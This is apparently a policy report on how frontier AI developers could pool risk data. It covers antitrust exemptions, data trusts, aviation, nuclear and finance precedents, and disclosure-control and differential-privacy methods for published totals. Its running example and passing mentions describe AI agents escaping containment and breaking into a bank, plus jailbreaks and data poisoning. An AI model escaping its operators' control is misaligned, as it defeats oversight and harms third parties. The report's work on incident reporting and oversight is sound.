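Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known request, writing in his September essay that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express). This is a modest request, and the half of the Schiff–Banks bill that covers exchanges would meet much of it. But Amodei made it as part of a plan for rivals to slow down together, and the request that Law360 reported in October was for a broad exemption.

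It also isn't clear who could issue such a waiver. An agency can say that it won't sue, but according to Mondaq, its interpretation can't create a new statutory exemption. If Amodei wants protection from lawsuits by subscribers as well as by the government, Congress would have to pass an exemption.

Most of the other support is for guidance. According to Just Security, RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market organisations asked for it in the agencies' public inquiry on cooperation between competitors. This shows that groups with quite different politics find the present law too vague, but not that they want an exemption, since they were answering a question about guidance.

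Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC now at the Mercatus Center, argues that vague law does the most damage in new industries. If lawyers block a useful project, nobody sees what it would have produced. He wants the agencies to say that they ordinarily won't challenge joint safety testing or common ways of reporting incidents. This protection wouldn't cover companies that agreed on price or output, kept rivals out without a technical or investment reason, or exchanged sensitive information the project didn't need. That would give the four developers a usable standard, although they could still argue for months about which information a register needs.

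*Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* (2026) asks for a safe harbor covering both AI security and AI safety. CEI complains that the 2014 statement focuses on technical details such as threat signatures and internet addresses, and doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data on which a model trains). This complaint is only partly convincing, since the wording of a jailbreak is a technical detail much like a threat signature, but the statement does leave a gap for dangerous-capability scores.

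CEI would also include hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. That goes too far, because accuracy is an ordinary part of a model's quality and developers compete on it. If A learned privately that B's model cites as many nonexistent court cases as A's does, A would have less reason to fix the problem.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) proposes four conditions under which the antitrust agencies would presume data sharing to be lawful, whatever the companies' market share. The conditions are that an independent third party runs the exchange, the data is aggregated or anonymised, nobody shares current prices, output, capacity or business plans, and other companies can join on equal terms. ICLE had pools of training data in mind. A register of incidents could meet most of these conditions, though with only four contributors it would be hard to keep the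 contributors anonymous. Sharing jailbreaks on equal terms would be dangerous, because a company with poor security could demand them too.

In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026), the investment firm a16z argues that safe harbors should depend partly on market power and concentration. It says startups suffer most from legal uncertainty because they can't afford a legal analysis of every project. A safe harbor with a strict market-share limit would help startups, but it would probably exclude the largest developers, whose data matters most for understanding the industry's risk.

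### Is existing law enough?

The most serious objection to an exemption is that developers don't need one. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Stanley Woodward, its current head, have both suggested that existing law allows legitimate cooperation on safety. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". But she was addressing how the government can act against a bad product, and said little about whether rivals may warn each other.

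Kanter is right about jailbreak signatures and probably right about incident counts. His argument is weaker for scores on unreleased models. Nobody knows whether a court would consider exchanging those scores legitimate, so a developer sharing them can't rely on the rule that legitimate cooperation is legal.

Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel preferred guidance to an exemption. One expert feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and pointed out that agencies can change guidance more easily. Another noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third admitted that the lack of an exemption might deter useful cooperation, but didn't think this justified cluttering the law with special exceptions. At least one panelist was willing to consider an exemption.

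The panel is weaker evidence against an exemption for risk data than it may seem, because the Chamber asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. An expert who opposes an exemption for such agreements might well accept one for sharing a list of escaped agents. The concern that rules will become obsolete is more relevant, since the Schiff–Banks bill has no expiry date. Congress could add one, though the repeated lapses of the 2015 Act show that expiry dates cause problems too.

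Supporters of an exemption can answer that guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states, and point to the September class action. But the subscribers sued over an alleged agreement to slow down, not over shared safety data. The suit is therefore good evidence that developers would need an exemption to slow down together, but much weaker evidence that they need one for a register of incidents.

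### Would an exemption protect the largest companies?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said at Georgetown University in September that if the companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He argued that regulation makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, and an exemption would then let the existing ones stop competing with each other. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

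Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest in the outcome because he competes with the companies that would benefit, but an exclusive group would also hurt smaller developers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

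Their argument applies strongly to joint delays, which would let the four largest developers keep selling their old models without fear that one of the others would release a better one. If the developers also persuaded Congress to require tests that startups can't afford, they wouldn't need to worry much about startups either.

The argument is weaker against a register of incidents, because reading about Heron's escape doesn't let B raise its prices or keep a startup out of the market. A startup could still suffer if the register's members refused to admit it. The bill doesn't require them to admit it, though its exclusion of boycotts might help the startup in court.

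Ferguson's record supports issuing guidance. ICLE recalls that when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation in 2024, he argued that guidance should properly inform the public of the FTC's position on enforcement. The White House promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies could meet much of the demand by stating which exchanges of risk data they consider lawful, and still keep their power to challenge a slowdown.

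If developers still held back for fear of private suits, Congress could enact the part of the Schiff–Banks bill on exchanges without the part on delays. Developers could then share Heron's hacking score with much less risk, and each would still have to decide for itself when to release its next model. This narrower exemption would be less useful against distillation if countering it requires developers to restrict access together. Just Security also proposes letting developers agree to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary pre-release access that a recent executive order requested. Congress could instead set a longer period itself, so that no developer would need its rivals' agreement.

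## Could a regulator or another trusted body hold the data?

Even with an antitrust exemption, someone would have to keep the register of incidents. The developers could give the job to a data trust, an intermediary legally bound to use the data only for stated purposes. METR's pilot in early 2026 was fairly close to a data trust, but METR had no power to demand data, and any company could quietly withdraw.

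### How a data trust would work

If developer A belonged to a data trust when Heron escaped, its report would go through roughly eight steps.

1. A fills in the same form as every other developer. If A counts every escaped agent and B counts every test in which agents escaped, the total means nothing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its own form in November 2026 so that victims describe attacks in consistent terms and analysts can spot linked ones, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). For AI, the think tank FAS proposes starting with the OECD's definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard, which would also cover situations likely to cause harm.
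2. A submits the form within a fixed time. The trust gives the escape a number, so that it doesn't count the event again when Northway Bank reports the break-in.
3. The trust's staff check the form against A's logs, preferably at A's offices, and look for events that A left out.
4. The people who can read Heron's name and score do no other work for regulators or developers, and can't join a rival for a year after they leave.
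5. The trust's charter lists what it may do with the report, such as warning other developers and estimating the industry's risk. It also rules some uses out. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, for example, promises that software flaws reported under that policy won't go to the interagency panel that decides whether the government should keep a flaw secret.
6. A second team checks every warning or statistic before release for anything that would reveal a trade secret or a release date. A can correct mistakes and ask for cuts, but it has no veto.
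7. After perhaps two years the trust deletes the raw logs and keeps a short coded record, so that it can still follow trends.
8. A pays a penalty if it lies, and a member of staff who leaks the report can be prosecuted. A contract can provide for damages, but only a statute can make the leak a crime.

### Who should hold the data

A regulator, an independent non-profit and an industry body would each be good at different parts of this.

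| | Regulator | Independent non-profit | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand data | Yes, if a statute grants it | By contract only, unless a statute helps | Over members only, who can leave |
| Public-records law | Applies, with exemptions | Normally doesn't apply | Normally doesn't apply |
| Antitrust risk for developers | Lowest, if reports are compulsory | Depends on what it sends back | Highest, because rivals run it |
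| Technical knowledge | Harder to hire on public salaries | Fairly good | Best |
| Main worry | It may punish those who report | It may depend on developers' money | It may protect its members |

A mix of public and private control is also possible. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority is a private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. An AI version could pay technical staff well and still be backed by law.

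### Compelled reports and competition law

A developer that reports because a statute orders it to hasn't made an agreement with its rivals, so section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. The hub-and-spoke theory fails too, because each developer has to file its report whether or not the others do. Developers can also lobby together for such a duty, because the Supreme Court has held since *Noerr* (1961) that antitrust law generally doesn't punish joint petitions to the government.

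Voluntary reports to an agency are also fairly safe if each developer decides separately to send them. But if the four developers set up a private trust and promise each other to contribute, they have made an agreement, and its legality depends mainly on what the trust sends back to them.

A government body that holds companies' data can harm competition even if no one breaks the law. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers actually charged, hoping that customers would shop around. Within a year, the average prices of the reported grades of concrete rose by 15 to 20%. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) concluded in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that higher demand and capacity limits explained little of the rise. The more likely cause was that each company could now see its rivals' discounts.

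An agency that sent every developer a monthly table of unreleased models' hacking scores would be making a similar mistake. If A saw from the table that no rival was close and delayed Heron, subscribers would have nobody to sue, because A had only obeyed the law and read the table. A reporting statute should therefore limit what the agency sends back to developers. Each could receive its own records, urgent warnings that don't name the developer that raised them, and combined figures too general to reveal a rival's plans.

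### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA took over as a neutral holder of the reports. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, whose analysts remove the names before anyone at the FAA sees them. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule by accident, reported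 it within ten days and has no other recent violation.

NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. It uses them to issue alerts about confusing charts, faulty equipment and similar hazards. Nobody can say how many crashes this has prevented, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

Pilots report largely because reporting protects their licences. AI engineers have no such licences, and their companies face few federal safety penalties, so a waiver would offer them little. An engineer at A who reported Heron's escape would worry more about being fired, so protection against retaliation would be closer to what the waiver gives pilots.

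In a second aviation programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), airlines contribute flight-recorder data and their employees' safety reports under agreements that forbid punitive use. The FAA launched the programme in 2007, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data. A board drawn from the FAA and the industry decides what MITRE may study. An airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole but can't look up a named competitor.

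More than 40 airlines take part, and they operate nearly all US commercial flights. Among other things, the programme helped the FAA find and change flight procedures in northern California that kept setting off warnings about high ground. The secrecy has also restricted the regulator's own staff. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general complained that FAA safety inspectors still had only limited access to the results.

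Airlines joined ASIAS because they were promised confidentiality, got useful comparisons in return, and didn't see safety data as a source of commercial advantage. A record of how steeply a plane descended doesn't help a rival predict next summer's fares. Similarly, a record of an engineer's mistake with a network rule gives an AI developer's rivals no commercially useful information, but Heron's hacking score does. Developers could probably build a system like ASIAS for incidents and near misses well before they could build one for evaluation results.

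### Nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its safety reports were at issue in *Critical Mass*. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other utilities inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The institute also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and sends the lessons to all members. Chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, and the grades are not made public.

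A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. The institute probably contributed to the decline, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes the utilities' cooperation to their belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. They also had a direct financial stake, because federal law makes every reactor owner help pay for an accident at any reactor. An owner's maximum contribution is now more than $100 million for each reactor it owns. Most of the utilities had regional monopolies, so a company that admitted a problem didn't lose customers to its neighbour.

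AI developers share only some of this common interest. A disaster caused by one model could bring restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure at A is good for B's sales. Congress could strengthen the common interest by making every frontier developer contribute to a compensation fund for large accidents. B would then want to know about A's near misses and would have a reason to complain if A hid them.

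The industry also needed a regulator. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, without enough effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's private pressure worked much better after that. Its president sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

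### Financial regulators

Banks must tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) about transactions that look like money laundering or other crimes. They file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. The law punishes banks that fail to report, protects those that do from lawsuits by their customers, and forbids them to tell the customer. Investigators can search the reports across banks, so they can find a launderer who divides his money among five banks. A similar search could find the criminal group that divided its work among four AI developers. Banks complain that they file many useless reports just to be safe, which is predictable when the law punishes them for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

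Hedge fund reporting is a closer parallel to pooled risk estimates. Since 2012, advisers to large private funds have reported borrowing and investments to the Securities and Exchange Commission on a confidential form, because regulators wanted to know whether many funds were exposed to the same danger. The forms now cover funds with more than $20 trillion in gross assets, and the Commission publishes only combined figures. The reporting didn't prevent the market for US government bonds from seizing up in March 2020, but Federal Reserve economists later used the forms to study how hedge funds behaved, which helped to explain the crisis.

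Banks and funds contribute data because they have to. American AI developers have no comparable federal duty, although California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* describes a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran that would give designated developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour and security failures to the Commerce Department. Those that missed the deadline would pay up to $2 million per violation for each day of delay. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

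Neither would work quickly. In 2022, Congress ordered a reporting system for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but the final rule did not reach the White House budget office for review until 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). That rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. A rule for a few AI developers ought to be simpler, but the developers would still argue over what counts as an incident.

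### Gold Eagle and the Warner bill

The federal government already runs one AI clearinghouse, but it collects information on software vulnerabilities rather than developers' risk data. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury to form the voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and get them fixed. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026.

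Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws, especially the large numbers that AI models find. It removes duplicates, and reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, an existing disclosure platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Anyone can submit a report, anonymously if they wish.

A could report an unknown flaw in Northway Bank's software to Gold Eagle, but Heron got in with a password it had found, so there would be no flaw to report. The escape wouldn't belong there either, because active incidents go through other channels, as Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains. Evaluation scores and risk estimates are also outside Gold Eagle's stated purpose.

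In Gold Eagle, government and industry engineers work on flaws together, and the confirmed findings go to software vendors, system operators and federal agencies. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that the flaws and suggested fixes later become public. Publishing a repaired flaw is sensible, but it makes Gold Eagle a poor model for keeping data secret permanently.

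The White House didn't name the companies involved in the clearinghouse (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*) and had not said how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*). At the launch, officials were still building a way to share information about the flaws without leaks (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though they expected some help in deciding which flaws to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

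Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), is much closer to a register of risk data. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collect voluntary reports of confirmed or suspected AI incidents from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers. It defines a safety incident as any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system endangers life, health, property or the environment. Heron's escape would qualify, and many near misses probably would too.

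NIST would see the full reports and give all reports of one incident a single identifier to prevent double counting. It would publish a database of the incidents it chose to include, naming those affected only if they agreed. The reports would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, and filing one wouldn't waive trade secret protection. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, but the developer couldn't veto publication.

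The bill is less clear about whether the developer would stay anonymous. It anonymises "those affected", which covers Northway but may not cover A, and NIST must identify causes, including the AI system itself. Even if A's name were removed, rivals would probably guess whose model it was from an entry about an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills that escaped in March.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) compares the system to aviation safety reporting. But the section of the bill that sets it up offers only confidentiality, without the waiver of penalties that persuades pilots to report. Confidentiality helps developers that already want to share, but gives others little reason to start. The American Institute of Physics listing, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), showed no co-sponsors for the bill.

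### Four objections to a central holder

The first worry is theft. On 24 November 2026, FinCEN disclosed that an intruder had accessed some of its systems. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reported that investigators had found no evidence of a breach of its main databases. *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (IBTimes UK, 2026) pointed out that FinCEN had not said whether the intruder took any data. Insiders may also leak data. In 2021 a former FinCEN adviser received a six-month prison sentence for conspiring to give suspicious activity reports to a journalist.

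A data trust can reduce the damage from a theft by holding less data. It needs to record that a jailbreak produced instructions for growing a pathogen, but not the instructions themselves. Transcripts and elicitation methods could stay on the developer's premises. This protects the most dangerous details, although a thief who stole the trust's records would still learn which companies had weak defences.

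Developers also have recent reason to fear punishment. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, and the administration imposed export controls that led the company to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Commerce Department fully lifted the controls on 30 June. Two weeks later, the Treasury became Gold Eagle's host agency.

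The information reportedly came from Amazon, not Anthropic, so a promise not to use a developer's own reports against it wouldn't have helped. A trust would also have to stop members from passing on what they learned through it. No government will promise to ignore an urgent danger, and none should. A reasonable compromise would let officials use a report to stop a continuing threat, but not to fine the developer that reported it promptly. They could still punish the same failure if they discovered it independently. Moran's bill, by contrast, lets the Commerce Department use reports for enforcement. Companies would file them, but their lawyers would make sure they contained as little as possible.

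Capture is a greater danger for an industry body than for a regulator, since the companies it judges fund it and may fill its board, as at the Frontier Model Forum. But a regulator can also become too friendly with companies whose experts it needs. Warner's bill would create a separate board to set standards for testing models. Some of its members would come from AI developers, and they would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of decisions that directly and materially benefit their employers. A data trust could adopt the same rules, be funded by a compulsory fee instead of donations, and let an outside auditor publish an annual review of how it handled reports.

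The hardest objection to answer is that developers may leave out their worst cases, since they choose which incidents to write up. An airline's flight recorder runs on every flight, and the trust could similarly ask for automatic records of every serious alert and check a random sample. If A had 200 serious alerts in a year and hid 10 of them, an auditor who picked 30 at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one hidden case. This works only if the list of alerts is complete, so the auditor would also need to test whether A's monitors were recording what they should. A company with something to hide wouldn't volunteer for such an audit, and a voluntary trust could do little more than publish its refusal.

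## Can industry totals be published without exposing one developer?

A data trust that keeps every developer's report confidential can still reveal one by publishing a total. Removing the companies' names from the figures can fail to prevent this, even with a great many contributors. NIST (2023), a draft guide to privacy, describes how in 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a professor, identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database without names by matching gender, zip code and date of birth against the public voter roll. A rival trying to identify one developer out of five may need only one detail rather than three.

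### Five developers and one total

Suppose five developers each tell a trust how many agent escapes they had last quarter. A reports 40, B 12, C 7, D 3 and E 1. If the trust published the five numbers without names, B would recognise its own 12 and guess that the 40 belonged to A, which runs the most agents. So the trust publishes only the total, 63.

B subtracts its own 12 escapes from the total and learns that the other four developers had 51 between them. A therefore had at most 51, a limit 27.5% above the true figure. No other developer can get as close to A's number on its own. E, for example, subtracts its 1 escape and gets a limit of 62, which is 55% above the true figure.

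If C tells B its count, B's upper limit on A's count falls to 44, only 10% above the true figure of 40. If C, D and E all publish their counts in their own safety reports, B can work out A's count exactly. An adviser who works for several of the developers could make the same calculation.

A developer that notices its figures can be worked out from a published total may stop reporting, or report inaccurate numbers if it is required to report. Statistical offices worry about the same reaction from companies that answer their surveys.

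### The rules that statistical offices use

The offices have had to deal with this problem for decades, because a region may have only a few mining companies and one of them may do nearly all the business. Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, collect the methods that European offices use. The chapter on company data, *Magnitude tabular data*, gives three main rules for deciding when a total is unsafe to publish:

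- The minimum frequency rule withholds a total that has too few contributors. The usual minimum is three, since two contributors can work out each other's figures.
- The dominance rule withholds a total if its *n* largest contributors supply more than *k*% of it.
- The p-percent rule withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within *p*%. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

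In the example, X − x₁ − x₂ is 63 − 40 − 12 = 11, which is 27.5% of A's 40. B overestimates A's figure by the same percentage.

| Rule | Calculation | May the trust publish 63? |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | There are five | Yes |
| Largest contributor at most 60% | A supplies 63.5% | No |
| Largest contributor at most 70% | A supplies 63.5% | Yes |
| Two largest at most 80% | A and B supply 82.5% | No |
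| Three largest at most 70% | A, B and C supply 93.7% | No |
| p = 20 | 11 is more than 8 | Yes |
| p = 25 | 11 is more than 10 | Yes |
| p = 30 | 11 is less than 12 | No |

A's share is also far above the 25% limit in the withdrawn antitrust safety zone.

A limit on the largest contributor's share alone is a poor test of whether a total is safe to publish. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which one company supplies 50,000 and another 49,000. The total passes a 90% limit because the largest share is only 50%, yet the second company can subtract its own figure and estimate the first company's at 51,000, just 2% too high.

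A dominance rule that limits the combined share of the two largest contributors takes this into account but can be too strict. An 80% limit is roughly equivalent to a p-percent rule with p = 25, but the trust's total fails the dominance rule and passes the p-percent rule, because the dominance rule compares the remaining 11 escapes with the total of 63, while the p-percent rule compares them with A's 40. The handbook sensibly prefers the p-percent rule, since A cares about how close a rival can get to A's own number.

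According to *Producing Safe Tables*, part of the manual for the disclosure-control program τ-ARGUS, it is not uncommon to limit the three largest contributors to 70% of a total. A total from four developers, such as the four companies in METR's pilot, could never meet that limit, because the three largest of four always supply at least 75%.

None of the rules determines how large *p* should be. A might not mind much if rivals estimated that it had about 50 escapes when it had 40, but it would probably mind if they could estimate its testing budget that closely, so the trust could use a lower *p* for escapes than for costs.

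The basic p-percent rule also assumes that B knows little about the smaller developers. If B can estimate the combined count of C, D and E to within 50%, its error on their 11 escapes is at most 5.5, so it can estimate A's count to within about 14%. That is closer than 20%, so the total that passed at p = 20 now fails. Frontier developers hire each other's staff and read each other's publications, so B may well be able to estimate the smaller developers' count that closely.

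*Magnitude tabular data* calls it absolutely essential to keep the value of *p* secret. In the example, if B knows that the trust uses *p* = 20 and that B itself has the second-highest count, it can infer from the published total that the other three developers had at least a fifth as many escapes as A. A and those three had 51 together, so A had at most 51 ÷ 1.2 = 42.5. B's upper limit for A is now 42, only 5% above the true count. Keeping *p* secret is awkward for a data trust, which would normally want to publish its rules, but it could let an outside auditor check the value in confidence.

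Finally, the trust has to treat each company as one contributor. If A reported through two subsidiaries with 20 escapes each and the trust counted them separately, the total would pass even at p = 100, although B would know just as much about A as before.

### How totals expose each other

A rival can work out a developer's count by comparing two totals, even if each total passes every test. Suppose developer F joins the trust in May and supplies its figures for the previous quarter. The trust revises that quarter's total from 63 to 72, so everyone can see that F had 9 escapes.

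A departure works much the same way. If A leaves and the next quarter's total is 25, its rivals will conclude that A used to account for about 38. They can't be certain, because the other counts may have changed too, but they would be close.

The trust could leave old totals unrevised and publish a new series only after at least three companies have joined or left. Because there are so few frontier developers, that might take years.

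Breakdowns cause the same problem. Suppose 36 of the 63 escapes happened in hacking tests, 20 in coding tests, 5 in biology tests and 2 in chemistry tests. The trust withholds the chemistry figure because it is small, but anyone can subtract the other three from 63 and get 2. So the trust has to withhold a second figure, such as biology's. Outsiders then know only that biology and chemistry total 7. But if all the biology escapes were A's and both chemistry escapes were D's, A can subtract its own 5 from the 7 and learn D's number.

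Preventing such calculations can mean withholding most of the figures. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) examines a US census of employment and wages that covers more than 10 million workplaces. The published tables omit about 60% of the census's roughly 3.6 million statistics for this reason.

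Even that may not be enough, because 54 bodies, including the federal statistics bureau, each own part of the data and can publish it. Webb and colleagues point out that someone could combine a federal table with one state's release to undo the protection of another state's data.

AI risk data could have the same weakness. From 2027, California must publish anonymised figures on incidents. If a private trust published a count for the same period that differed only by including E, subtracting California's figure from it would give E's count, even though neither publisher had broken its own rules. To prevent this, publishers would have to plan their releases together, which is harder if one of them is in Brussels.

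### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a more systematic approach that mathematically limits how much a published result can reveal about any one contributor, usually by adding random noise. NIST says the result will be about the same whether or not a contributor supplies its data.

Formally, let M be the procedure that turns the data into a published figure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only by the presence of one contributor. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

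P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with A's data as without it. A rival who thought there was a 50% chance that A's data was in the total could be at most 73% sure after seeing the result. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is a thorough introduction to the theory.

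The simplest way to meet the definition for a total is the Laplace mechanism, which has three steps:

1. The publisher works out the total's sensitivity, the most it can change when one contributor's data is added or removed.
2. It divides the sensitivity by ε to get the scale of the noise, *b*.
3. It draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with that scale and adds it to the true total.

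A Laplace distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with a probability density at *x* proportional to e^(−|x|/b). If one contributor's data moves the true total by the full sensitivity, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b), which is e^ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b.

The amount of noise the trust needs to add depends on what it wants to hide. To hide a whole developer whose count is capped at 40, it needs noise with a scale of 40 at ε = 1. The standard deviation is about 57, nearly as large as the total. The published figure has about a 37% chance of being off by more than 40 and about a 10% chance of being negative.

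To hide a single escape, the trust needs noise with a scale of only 1, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published figure will be within 3 of the true total about 95% of the time. But B can still subtract its own 12 and conclude that the others had 51, give or take 3. The noise makes it hard to tell whether A had 39 or 40 escapes, but it does almost nothing to hide that A had dozens.

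Both versions satisfy the definition at ε = 1, so a developer can't tell from ε alone how much protection it is getting. NIST warns that two guarantees with the same ε aren't directly comparable if they protect different units.

The trust could reduce the noise in the first version by lowering the cap. With a cap of 12, the standard deviation falls to 17. But A's 40 escapes then count as 12, so the true total of 63 becomes 35 before the trust adds any noise. A higher cap requires more noise. To allow for the 1,200 agents of OpenAI's July 2026 escape, the trust would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1,700. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and Pujol, 2023) describes this trade-off between noise and bias in data on company payrolls, where one hospital may employ most of a rural area's workers.

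A larger ε would improve accuracy but weaken the privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the standard deviation is under 6, but a result could be 22,000 times as likely with A's data as without it.

Each additional release weakens the protection. Four quarterly totals at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 4. To keep the yearly figure at 1, the trust could give each quarter 0.25, but the standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 226. The publisher can at least calculate this loss of protection in advance, which it can't easily do when it withholds figures instead.

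Differential privacy works well for a census because the noise depends on how much one person can change the result, not on the size of the population. There are too few frontier developers for the noise to be small relative to their total. With 500 developers averaging as many escapes as these five, the total would be 6,300, and a standard deviation of 57 would hardly matter.

### Hiding the number instead of the company

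Statisticians have looked for a level of protection between hiding one incident and hiding a whole company. Seeman and colleagues propose giving larger contributors weaker protection under a published formula. In one of their examples, a workplace with 150 employees loses three times as much privacy as one with 50. Among AI developers, A would get the weakest protection, and its count is already the easiest to estimate. Webb and colleagues think unequal protection is hard to justify as public policy. A could also leave a voluntary trust that protected it less than other members.

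Webb and colleagues note that a large company's presence in the data usually isn't secret. Everyone knows, for example, that Disneyland exists and has employees. Hiding one employee would protect it too little, while hiding the whole resort, with about 36,000 employees, would make the region's statistics meaningless. They propose hiding the exact figure within a band of nearby values, which is wide relative to size for a small company and wide in absolute terms for a large one.

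A crude version for the trust would make it hard to tell A's 40 escapes from 30 or 50. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would then need a scale of 10, which gives a standard deviation of about 14, so the published total might be 55 or 75. Readers could still notice if escapes tripled, but not if they rose by a tenth. This is probably the best use of noise for so few companies, although the developers would have to agree on how wide this range should be.

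The noise protects only what the trust publishes. NIST points out that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee. Unless the developers compute the total without revealing their counts to anyone, someone still has to hold all five counts.

### What each remedy loses

The trust could also publish something less precise than a total, or publish it later or to fewer people.

| Remedy | What rivals learn in the example | What readers lose |
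|---|---|---|
| Broader categories | Less about A's escapes, if other developers have more incidents of the other kinds | Which danger is growing |
| Two-year delay | The same as before, but two years late | Early warning |
| Range, such as 50 to 99 | A had at most 87 escapes | Any change from 52 to 98 |
| Median | Some developer had exactly 7 | Almost everything about the worst developer |
| Five more contributors with 2 escapes each | A had at most 61 | Comparison with earlier totals |
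| Release to officials only | Nothing, if the officials keep it secret | Public scrutiny |
| Rate per 100,000 test runs | Little, unless they can estimate the number of runs | The scale of the problem |

Broader categories hide a developer's count better when different developers dominate different kinds of incident. Suppose the numbers of safeguard failures are 20 for A, 45 for B, 30 for C, 15 for D and 10 for E. Adding the escapes brings the total to 183, of which A has 60 and B has 57. B can now conclude only that A had at most 126 incidents, more than twice the true number. But if the next total is 220, nobody outside the trust can tell whether more agents escaped or more users got past the safeguards.

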